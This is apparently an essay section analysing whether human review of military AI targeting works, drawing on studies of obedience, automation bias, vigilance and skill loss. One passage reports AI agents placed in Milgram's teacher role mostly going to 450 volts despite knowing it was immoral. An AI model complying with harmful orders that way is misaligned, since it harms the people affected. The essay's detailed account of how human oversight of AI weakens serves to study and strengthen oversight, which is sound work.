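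People also care less about procedure when they have strong moral views about the outcome. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen showed this in surveys during the dispute over Elián González, a Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami would not return him to his father. Americans with a strong moral conviction about the case judged the government's handling of it mostly by whether the boy ended up where they thought he belonged. Correct procedure would probably not reconcile people to a strike they considered murder. But few people have a moral conviction about whether a confidence threshold should be 0.8 or 0.9, and an orderly process may be all the reassurance they want on such questions.

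People place less of this trust in software than in humans when a decision seems to call for human judgment. Min Kyung Lee (2018) described management decisions to online participants, who thought an algorithm was as fair as a human manager at assigning work but less fair at hiring and evaluating people. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people considered a hearing before an AI judge less fair than one before a human judge. The gap narrowed if the AI heard the parties and gave a decision they could understand.

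Adding a person can close much of the gap in perceived legitimacy between software and human decisions. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany about ways of making European Union decisions. Respondents tended to see decisions by software alone as illegitimate. When software made the proposal and politicians decided, respondents rated the process and its results about as highly as when politicians did everything. Respondents judged only descriptions of these procedures, so their approval didn't depend on politicians having corrected any proposals.

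Armed forces offer the public much the same assurance when they say that a human approves every strike. A stricter experiment would tell some respondents that the human had approved every proposal unchanged. Acceptance might well fall. If so, the share of proposed targets that human reviewers reject would be one of the more important numbers for an armed force to publish.

### When a machine gives the instruction

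Suri and colleagues told about half of the players in the coin game that ChatGPT had chosen the rule. Of these, 64.3 percent followed it, almost the same share as when a human had chosen it. The researchers had predicted that fewer people would follow ChatGPT's rule, partly because people feel less close to a machine. Players did feel less close to ChatGPT, rating their closeness to it 3.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 5.7 for a fellow participant.

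Players who felt closer to the rule-setter still expected more compliance from others and let those expectations guide them more, whether a person or a machine had set the rule. This partly supports Haslam and Reicher. Identifying with a machine seems to help people follow its rule, but it is not necessary. The players may also have been thinking of the researchers, who were human and had designed the game in both cases.

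*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which the stakes seemed higher. A robot led people one at a time to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot, now lit up and pointing with its arms, directed people to a back exit and away from the marked door they had entered through. All 26 followed it, including the 13 it had just guided badly.

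Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* says the researchers speculated that the robot had become an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. Following the robot may have been reasonable, since it had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side and might have known where the fire was. Most participants later said they thought it knew more than they did. The experiment had no human guide for comparison, so it cannot show whether people defer more to a robot than to a firefighter who gets lost.

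The researchers then made the error more obvious by having the robot direct six more people to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reported that two squeezed past the couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until someone fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again. The plainly absurd instruction led some people to refuse and left others unable to decide, but a lowered threshold gives people no such visible sign that something is wrong.

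Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, argued in an article for the Modern War Institute that a machine's authority comes mainly from "expert power", the belief that it knows or can do something its user cannot. Armed forces rarely pair a system with someone expert enough to audit its output. Hawkins suggests that inexperienced leaders may defer more than experienced ones, which would be a concern wherever faster targeting moves approval down to junior officers.

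*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used a shortened version of Milgram's procedure in which either a professor or a humanoid robot told people to give the shocks. Two people withdrew from each group, according to Science in Poland, so 18 of 20 obeyed in both. With groups this small, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. People had also set up the experiment in a university laboratory, and participants may have obeyed the robot because they saw it as acting for the university. That would make the finding more relevant to armed forces, whose software always has an institution behind it. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) found that robots can also get people to do dull work.

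*When Humans Obey AI* describes six studies with 972 people. In the last study, a chatbot running on GPT-4o told participants to cheat in a dice game. Participants cheated more if they had scored higher on a questionnaire measuring belief that AI has legitimate authority and readiness to defer to it. High scorers also tended to be less agreeable and more manipulative or callous, so some of them may have wanted to cheat and been glad of the excuse. Neither Milgram's account nor Haslam and Reicher's treats this as a main reason for compliance.

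An armed force could instead give the reviewer's job to software, but that might not produce more refusals. When Israeli researchers put AI agents in the role of the teacher in Milgram's experiment, 79 percent went to 450 volts, according to Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*.

### What refusal takes

Participants in Milgram's experiments had little to lose by refusing. Milgram had told them that the money was theirs whatever happened, and they could expect never to see the experimenter again. In *The Perils of Obedience*, he describes a woman who stopped calmly and politely, saying that she did not want to be responsible for harming the learner. Others may have continued mostly because it was awkward to defy a man to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of Milgram's conditions in which an average of about 55 percent of participants continued to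 the end when stopping meant an open clash with the experimenter, compared with about 11 percent when it did not.

This is good news for human review of single targets, because an analyst can reject a truck with a click, without confronting anyone. Objecting to the threshold that put the truck on the list is harder, because the analyst has to tell a superior that the policy is wrong.

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a person who overruled a machine. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says people have someone like Petrov in mind when they want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons. On 26 September 1983 Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He later said that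 he phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was right, since sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the warnings.

Petrov had several advantages that an analyst at a targeting screen may lack. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five looked wrong. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Radar operators, whose equipment was independent of the satellites, told him they saw nothing, although protocol required him to go by the computer. He was also responsible for making the report. He had trained as an engineer, and he thought colleagues with purely military training would have passed the alarm on. Even so, he later said he had been far from certain.

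Petrov had only a few minutes to decide about a nuclear war, but that is more than the 72 seconds per decision that a cell of twenty would have at the pace US Army leaders have hoped for. He also had to judge a single strange event, while an analyst has to judge hundreds of ordinary ones. When one platform combines the drone video, radar and intercepted calls, an analyst may also struggle to find a second source that the same software has not already sorted.

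The Soviet army did not reward him. His superiors praised him at first and then reprimanded him for not updating his logbook during the alarm. He moved to a less sensitive post and retired early, though he denied that anyone had forced him out.

Major Harold Hering lost his Air Force career after asking a question about launch orders. He had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and was training in 1973 to launch Minuteman nuclear missiles. In class, he asked how he could know that an order to launch had come from a sane president. Launch crews could verify that an order was authentic by checking its codes, but they had no way to tell whether the person who sent it was in his right mind, or whether anyone had checked. The Air Force took Hering off the course. He argued that someone who might have to kill millions of people needed an answer, and the Air Force replied that the question was beyond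 what a launch officer needed to know. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He left the service and became a truck driver.

Hering had not disobeyed anyone, and had said he would carry out a lawful order. There is a case for the Air Force's decision, because deterrence depends on an enemy's belief that crews will launch, and a crew that wants to examine the president first weakens that belief. But his treatment also showed the other trainees what could happen to them if they asked such a question. Petrov had doubted one reading, and within half an hour the absence of explosions had shown that he was right, but Hering's question was about the rule itself, so no instrument reading or later event would settle it.

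## Automation bias and what the experiments measure

Harold Hering noticed a gap in the rules and asked about it. Premise 2 of the compliance argument concerns the more basic question of whether people check a machine's output well enough to notice when it is wrong.

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes people using the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for looking and thinking carefully. It distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on wrong machine advice, as when software marks a farmer's truck as a launcher and an analyst confirms it. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when the software doesn't mark a real launcher and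 the analyst never looks at it.

### What counts as bias

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that a wrong decision made with a machine's help shows automation bias only if evidence against the machine was within the person's reach. The bias is weak when people never consult that evidence, and strong when they know about it and follow the machine anyway. Suppose a machine identifies a truck as a launcher, but a second drone feed shows hay in the back. An analyst who never opens the feed shows the weak form, and one who sees the hay and still confirms a launcher shows the strong form.

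Jovchevski and colleagues also don't count mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. This is fair to the analyst, but it leaves out much of what matters for the compliance argument. If a headquarters gives her 72 seconds for each decision, she may, through no fault of her own, check less than the software's reliability warrants. An experiment that gives people time to check therefore tests only part of premise 2.

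Complacency means monitoring a machine too little, whether or not it makes a mistake. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tried out the company's Autopilot in 2016. He wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed his exits while busy with messages and calls. He had stopped watching the road, though the software had not given him bad advice.

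Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because people who seem to rely on a machine too much may be making mistakes for reasons other than too much trust. For example, telling an analyst to trust the software less would not help much if she already distrusts it and searches the whole image, but misses an unmarked launcher because the software's yellow boxes keep drawing her eye.

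Armed forces also have to worry about the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting machine advice that should have been followed. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after finding that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster who made more. Both errors have led to deaths in war. A Patriot missile crew accepted a wrong classification in 2003, and the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct one in 1988.

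Experimenters usually sort the results into four cells.

| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Under-reliance, often labelled algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance, often labelled automation bias | Correct rejection |

The table has no obvious place for errors of omission, since the machine gives no advice to follow. It also classifies single decisions, while good reliance is a habit that spans many. If a system is right 95 times in 100, a sensible person who cannot check its answers will follow it all 100 times and be counted in the "automation bias" cell five times. A sensible person will also ignore advice that is no better than a coin toss, and will often be counted in the "algorithm aversion" cell for doing so. An armed force should want calibrated trust, which is reliance that rises and falls with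 the system's actual reliability.

### Students with a monitoring aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives a fuller account. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a moving circle on target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

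Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) told the industry that the findings should cause alarm.

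But the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so an airline that cared only about the total would install the aid.

The students' own judgment added less than one correct response in 100 to what the aid would have achieved alone. Someone who always followed the aid would have got 88 of the 100 events right, and the students averaged 88.67. They made up for between five and six of the aid's 12 mistakes, but got about five events wrong that the aid had handled correctly. They were undergraduates earning course credit, with a joystick to attend to, and a professional would probably add more. Still, an armed force that presents human review as a safeguard should want to know how much its own analysts add, which is not hard to calculate.

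The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it gave correct instructions about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who thought it made more mistakes made fewer errors themselves. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. That feeling is a little like Milgram's agentic state, but the students answered these questions only after the task, and some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

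In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made about as many errors as students working alone. The second student, acting as co-pilot, also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a real co-pilot has other work. Two rebellious teachers had sharply reduced obedience in Milgram's experiment, but his participants already knew that something was wrong and needed support to act on it, while Skitka's students needed somebody to notice the problem. Teaching the students about the two types of error reduced errors of commission but not of omission.

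### Pilots and other experts

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and others, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist wrongly advised crews to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of those crews shut it down, compared with a quarter of the crews using a traditional checklist.

In the later study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots on simulated flights received a false engine fire alert. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other signs of a fire. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the rule but did not apply it, so an airline could have learned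 very little from a written test about how they would behave.

Skitka attributed such errors mainly to people's wish to save effort, but also to their tendency to do less when they share a task and to see the computer as an authority. Aviation Today suggested self-doubt as another reason. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that the computer has information he has missed. That would apply to many military reviewers, who see a target only after software has processed it.

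Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010. They concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that practice does not eliminate either. They thought both problems come from how people divide their attention, and that complacency is worst when people have other tasks to attend to. A later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias even among people doing a single task, such as reading a scan.

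Experience may reduce the problem in some fields. Thomas Dratsch and others found in 2023 that wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, but the less experienced ones followed the suggestions more often. But among Mosier's pilots, the more experienced ones made more errors of omission. Long experience with a system that almost always alerts them to problems may lead people to assume that nothing is wrong when it gives no alert.

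Parasuraman and Manzey also found that automation bias tends to be stronger when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis. If that holds for targeting, people are likely to defer more to the Maven system when it proposes a weapon for a target than when it draws a box around a truck.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Participants in the earlier experiments did not think they were deciding whether to kill anyone. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested that decision by asking participants to imagine directing an armed drone. The researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so that they could not avoid blame by never firing.

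In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each. A symbol on each image marked the people there as enemies or as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot then gave its own opinion, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had described itself as fallible. It wasn't analysing the images, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds regardless of whether the participant was right.

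| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Students deferred as much to a projected image as to a life-sized machine in the room. Online, people changed their answers in 68 percent of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and gestured, and in 65 percent with a plain device that answered in a text box. The lack of a face would not make an analyst less likely to defer to ordinary software.

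Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong propensity to overtrust unreliable AI. Their participants gave it far more weight than it deserved, but it is not clear that this was unreasonable. Once the symbol disappeared, they could check the advice only against a faint memory, and nobody told them how well they or the robot were doing. Their behavior barely fits Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias.

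On average, the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of five and their own 2.9. Someone who believed the robot was better, and had no other evidence, would be sensible to change their answer whenever the robot disagreed, especially if they were unsure. Students who changed their answers had been less confident at the start (49 out of 100) than those who kept them (66).

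The students also had little chance of discovering that the advice was random. A student who was right 72 percent of the time would disagree with a robot that was right 90 percent of the time in about four rounds out of 12, if their mistakes were independent. The random robot disagreed in six. Few people would notice the difference, and an analyst who never learns what happened to the people in the truck would have similar trouble recognizing bad advice.

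So the experiment is best read as evidence that people assume a machine's record is good when they know nothing about it. That is a problem if an armed force fields a system before measuring its accuracy where it will be used. The researchers stress that the task was not a model of real targeting, in which analysts can usually look at the image again.

More reassuringly, people in both groups were less willing to change a first answer of "civilian" than a first answer of "enemy", so at least some of them needed more persuading to kill than to spare.

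### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy's, using features such as wing and tail shape. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more rounds in which they had either seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

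After most answers, respondents received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. Respondents could then keep their answer or change it.

Respondents changed their answers 23 percent of the time, but that figure includes cases in which the adviser agreed with them. With two possible answers and advice that was right half the time, about half of the advice must have agreed. If nearly all the changes followed a disagreement, respondents changed their answers in a little under half of disagreements. That is still lower than the 58 and 67 percent in the drone experiments. The task may explain the remaining gap, since many respondents could look for the features themselves instead of trying to remember a symbol.

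The study's main finding is that people with a little background in AI were the most likely to change an answer on its advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured background with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent for those with somewhat more background, and 16 percent for those at the top. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They interpret the pattern to mean that complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and the well informed use it about as much as they should.

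The curve is plausible, but it measures how often people changed their answers, counting a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, so there is also little data at the upper end. Another of the study's results is better evidence of calibration. Among people who had done poorly in practice, those who knew more about AI used its advice more accurately, and the success rate rose with knowledge from about 50 percent to nearly 70.

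Whether people deferred more to the human or the AI depended on how the adviser's training was described. Respondents changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the adviser was said to have extensive testing and training, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. They seem to have thought that an AI still in training was more reliable than a human still in training, although nothing in the description supported this.

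The task was hard for most participants. During practice, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing has little to lose by taking advice, and participants who scored zero in practice changed their answers on AI advice more often than those with perfect scores.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could confirm the right answer using a guide.

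Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. Cadets were classed as rejecting right advice in 44.4 percent of rounds, and civilians in 45.1 percent. If these figures are right, people relied on the AI too little several times as often as they relied on it too much, which would seriously weaken premise 2, at least for people deciding one case at a time.

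The percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. A statistical model that Kahn and colleagues restricted to rounds with wrong advice estimates the chance of following it at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The study defined following as changing one's answer to fit the advice, but these rounds still include some in which the wrong advice matched a participant's wrong first answer, so the participant had no reason to change it.

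The last row gives a rough estimate, based on the practice scores, of how often wrong advice overturned a right answer. In practice, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. The estimate assumes that each group did as well in the easier rounds as in practice and that half of the advice was wrong.

| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
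| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong advice (model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer (estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The cadets perform well on all of these measures, but a defence ministry that quoted only the top row would give a very flattering picture of human review. An officer who wants to know how often analysts will abandon a correct judgement when the software disagrees needs the bottom row.

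The figures for rejecting right advice have a bigger problem. Civilians had 1,592 of these rounds, so they received right advice in roughly 800. The study counts 718 rejections, which would mean that civilians rejected about nine in ten pieces of right advice. The count probably includes people who rejected nothing, because they were already right, received advice that agreed with them, and kept their answer.

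Removing these cases, again using the practice scores, leaves roughly 300 real rejections among the civilians, compared with 143 cases of following wrong advice. Too little reliance was probably still their more common error, by about two to one. Among the cadets, roughly 30 of the 229 rejections remain, compared with 20 cases of following wrong advice. This difference is too small to show which error was more common, because the order would reverse if the cadets had been right slightly more often than they were during practice.

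Someone who keeps a wrong answer doesn't necessarily distrust AI, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have felt sure of their first answer. The advice was right only half the time, so ignoring all of it would have been a good policy, even though that would have meant rejecting right advice as well as wrong. In the easier rounds, people could have found the correct answer by comparing the aircraft with the guide again. Both kinds of error may come largely from not making that second comparison.

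### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets better at using it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were warier of it, although more cadets than civilians found it exciting. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed.

But the study does not show that this knowledge made the difference. In the model restricted to wrong advice, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow it. Neither practice scores nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow it, but being at West Point did. West Point selects its students carefully, and the director of their course had emailed these students the survey, so they may have tried harder than people filling in an online questionnaire.

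The two surveys were also three years apart. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had been released and its mistakes widely publicised. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task of identifying aircraft has not changed and that the average person still knows little about AI. This may be right about the average person, but the comparison is with university-educated people in their early twenties, who were among the quickest to start using chatbots.

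Cadets are not yet officers, and a cadet who misidentifies an aircraft in a 12-minute survey harms nobody. Real stakes could make people check more carefully, or they could add stress that makes people rely more on a machine. The test could not detect errors of omission, because participants always answered before any advice arrived and could not revise their answers in rounds without advice.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is the study's most encouraging result. But the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. The cadets were trusting a description of the testing, as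 officers usually must. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but it is also close to premise 1, since someone else's assurance that the proper procedure had been followed made them more willing to accept the result.

### Answering before the machine does

In both the drone experiments and the aircraft surveys, people gave their own judgment before they saw the advice. With Maven, by contrast, the analyst sees the software's box before she judges the image.

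The order probably matters, because people who have committed themselves to an answer have a reason to defend it and have looked at the evidence at least once. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate before they receive AI advice could reduce overtrust. If so, these experiments already include one of the better protections against automation bias, and they will tend to understate how much people defer when the machine's advice comes first. Skitka's students and Mosier's pilots used systems that gave advice first, and they followed wrong instructions far more often than the cadets did.

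Premise 2 therefore holds best for busy people who see the machine's answer before forming their own and have to go out of their way to find contrary evidence. It is weakest for people who have already judged the case and can easily look again. Many of them will stick to their own view even when they should change it, which counts against the idea that people go along with machines as a matter of course.

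### Advice in sentences

Large language models may make wrong advice harder to catch, because they can produce a fluent argument for it. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six medical cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 73 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for those who received sound advice. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, but it was not enough to protect them. Doctors are used to looking for flaws in an argument, so the result is worrying for intelligence staff who do similar work.

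People may be more guarded when the advice is openly moral. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants often questioned whether a program could understand right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody described following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. But few recommendations in a targeting system look like moral advice. What people write about their own decisions is also limited evidence of how they decided, since Mosier's pilots too described a sensible rule after nearly all of them had broken it.

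## Why human review weakens with use

Most experiments on automation bias test people on an unfamiliar machine for a single session, but armed forces use their machines for years. Premise 3 of the compliance argument is that people check a machine less the more often they use it. If that is right, a headquarters that tests its analysts in their first week could get a good result and still be relying on it long after the analysts have begun to check less.

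### Attention during a watch

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). The operators were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens on flights over the Bay of Biscay. Mackworth reproduced the job in a laboratory. For two hours, people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported each time it made a double jump.

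*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on what this research means for tank crews, reports that accuracy falls by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declines more slowly. Other experimenters have since found a similar fall in many tasks, with at least half of it usually coming in the first 15 minutes.

Supervising a ship's automatic gun resembles watching a dial more than confirming yellow boxes does, because an analyst has to respond to every box. Wrong labels are still rare among routine ones, though, and attention falls faster when routine events come faster. Giving people more to monitor doesn't reliably help. In some experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in performance, though they missed signals throughout. In another, performance with only three displays fell from the first signal onward.

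*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports Mackworth's finding that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance. Urging people to concentrate had no effect. These findings are a good reason to give analysts breaks, but a decline that rest can reverse doesn't show that analysts check less carefully in their sixth month than in their first.

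### When mistakes are rare

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, a problem that has less to do with tiredness. They asked people to search images for a target and varied the share of images that contained one. Searchers missed 7 percent of the targets when that share was 50 percent and 30 percent when it was 1 percent, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have since found it in searches of mammograms and baggage X-rays.

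Reviewers are more likely to miss a machine's mistakes when those mistakes are rare. An analyst whose software mislabels every second truck will check every label carefully. If it mislabels one in a hundred, she has good reason to expect the next label to be right.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects about as well, but they became much more willing to answer that no target was present. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because some studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

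Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation, described in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and inspect less of each image. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention. A rule that analysts must spend at least a minute on each target would help more with searches that end too soon than with lapses of attention.

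The effect may be weaker in a targeting cell than in a laboratory, because analysts often never learn whether a truck was really a launcher. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after each image whether they had been right, because with rare targets this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback can therefore make people worse at catching rare mistakes, although it helped Mackworth's tired observers. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even start to count doubtful cases as the rare kind, so an analyst who has found no mistakes all week might grow suspicious of ordinary labels.

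One older finding comes closer to premise 3. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several studies in which people practised with frequent or rare signals and then took a test. Those who had practised with frequent signals did better, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare. An analyst who learned her job on a very accurate system may likewise keep expecting few mistakes after the system moves to a country where it makes many.

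### Time and volume

According to *Errors in visual search*, people miss plainly visible targets more or less at random, and little may help except more time and attention. An example with invented numbers shows the drawback of taking that extra time.

A system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and ten reviewers take 100 each. At ten minutes a case, each reviewer needs 16.7 hours, or about two working days. At one minute a case, each needs 1.7 hours. If careful review catches 80 percent of the mistakes, 10 get through. If hurried review catches 30 percent, 35 get through. (The example ignores right recommendations that reviewers reject by mistake.)

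US Army leaders hoped to make a thousand decisions an hour. Spending ten minutes on each would take 167 people reviewing at once, so a targeting cell of 20 could spend only about 72 seconds on each. Israeli officers have described spending even less time, about 20 seconds, on some of the targets that the Lavender system proposed.

In the next table, the machine has improved, but the reviewers and their catch rates are the same. The last column shows how many extra hours careful review takes for each extra mistake it catches.

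| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Get through careful review | Get through hurried review | Extra hours per extra mistake caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 35 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 300 |

With 50 mistakes in 1,000, careful review takes 150 more hours than hurried review and catches 25 more mistakes, or one for every six extra hours. With a single mistake in 1,000, it takes 300 extra hours to catch one more. A commander short of staff will find careful review harder to justify each time the software improves, although a mistake that gets through kills as many people as before. The prevalence effect would make careful review even harder to justify, because reviewers would also catch a smaller share of the mistakes as they became rarer.

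Cutting back on review can still be reasonable. Hurried reviewers let through 7 of the better machine's 10 mistakes, which is fewer than the 10 that get past careful review of the worse machine. Cutting back becomes dangerous if the enemy changes its methods and the software goes back to making 50 mistakes, because hurried reviewers would then let 35 through. They would also reject 15 recommendations instead of 3, so someone who counted rejections could notice the change.

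### Skills that people stop using

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described a slower problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Engineers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the same operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Stepping in takes at least as much skill as the old job, but the operator no longer gets the practice.

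*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) draws on Bainbridge to argue that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one. That isn't true of every task, since deciding whether a yellow box on a screen contains a truck is much easier than searching a province for trucks. The argument applies better to a score that software has built from months of a person's movements and phone calls, which an analyst could hardly judge without redoing the work.

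Good measurements of skill loss are scarce. One of the best comes from Poland, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4 percent in the three months after. Something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the two periods, but the result suggests that experienced people can lose skill within months. Analysts who joined after Maven may have less skill to lose, because some will never have learned to search images without it.

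Moral judgment may also need practice. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea that people develop moral judgment by using it, and warns that it may weaken if checklists and prompts replace it. This is plausible, since an officer who has never had to decide how much civilian harm a target is worth will find the question hard when software gives a bad answer. Such a decline in judgment would be very difficult to measure.

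### Who takes the blame

Reviewers also have to think about what will happen to them if they are wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed when a system they barely controlled fails. Blaming the nearest human can protect the technology and the organisation that chose it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

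Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies that made the software blamed its users. The police chief said the software had not failed and called the investigation "horrible", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the chief and the companies were responsible for putting such a poor system into use.

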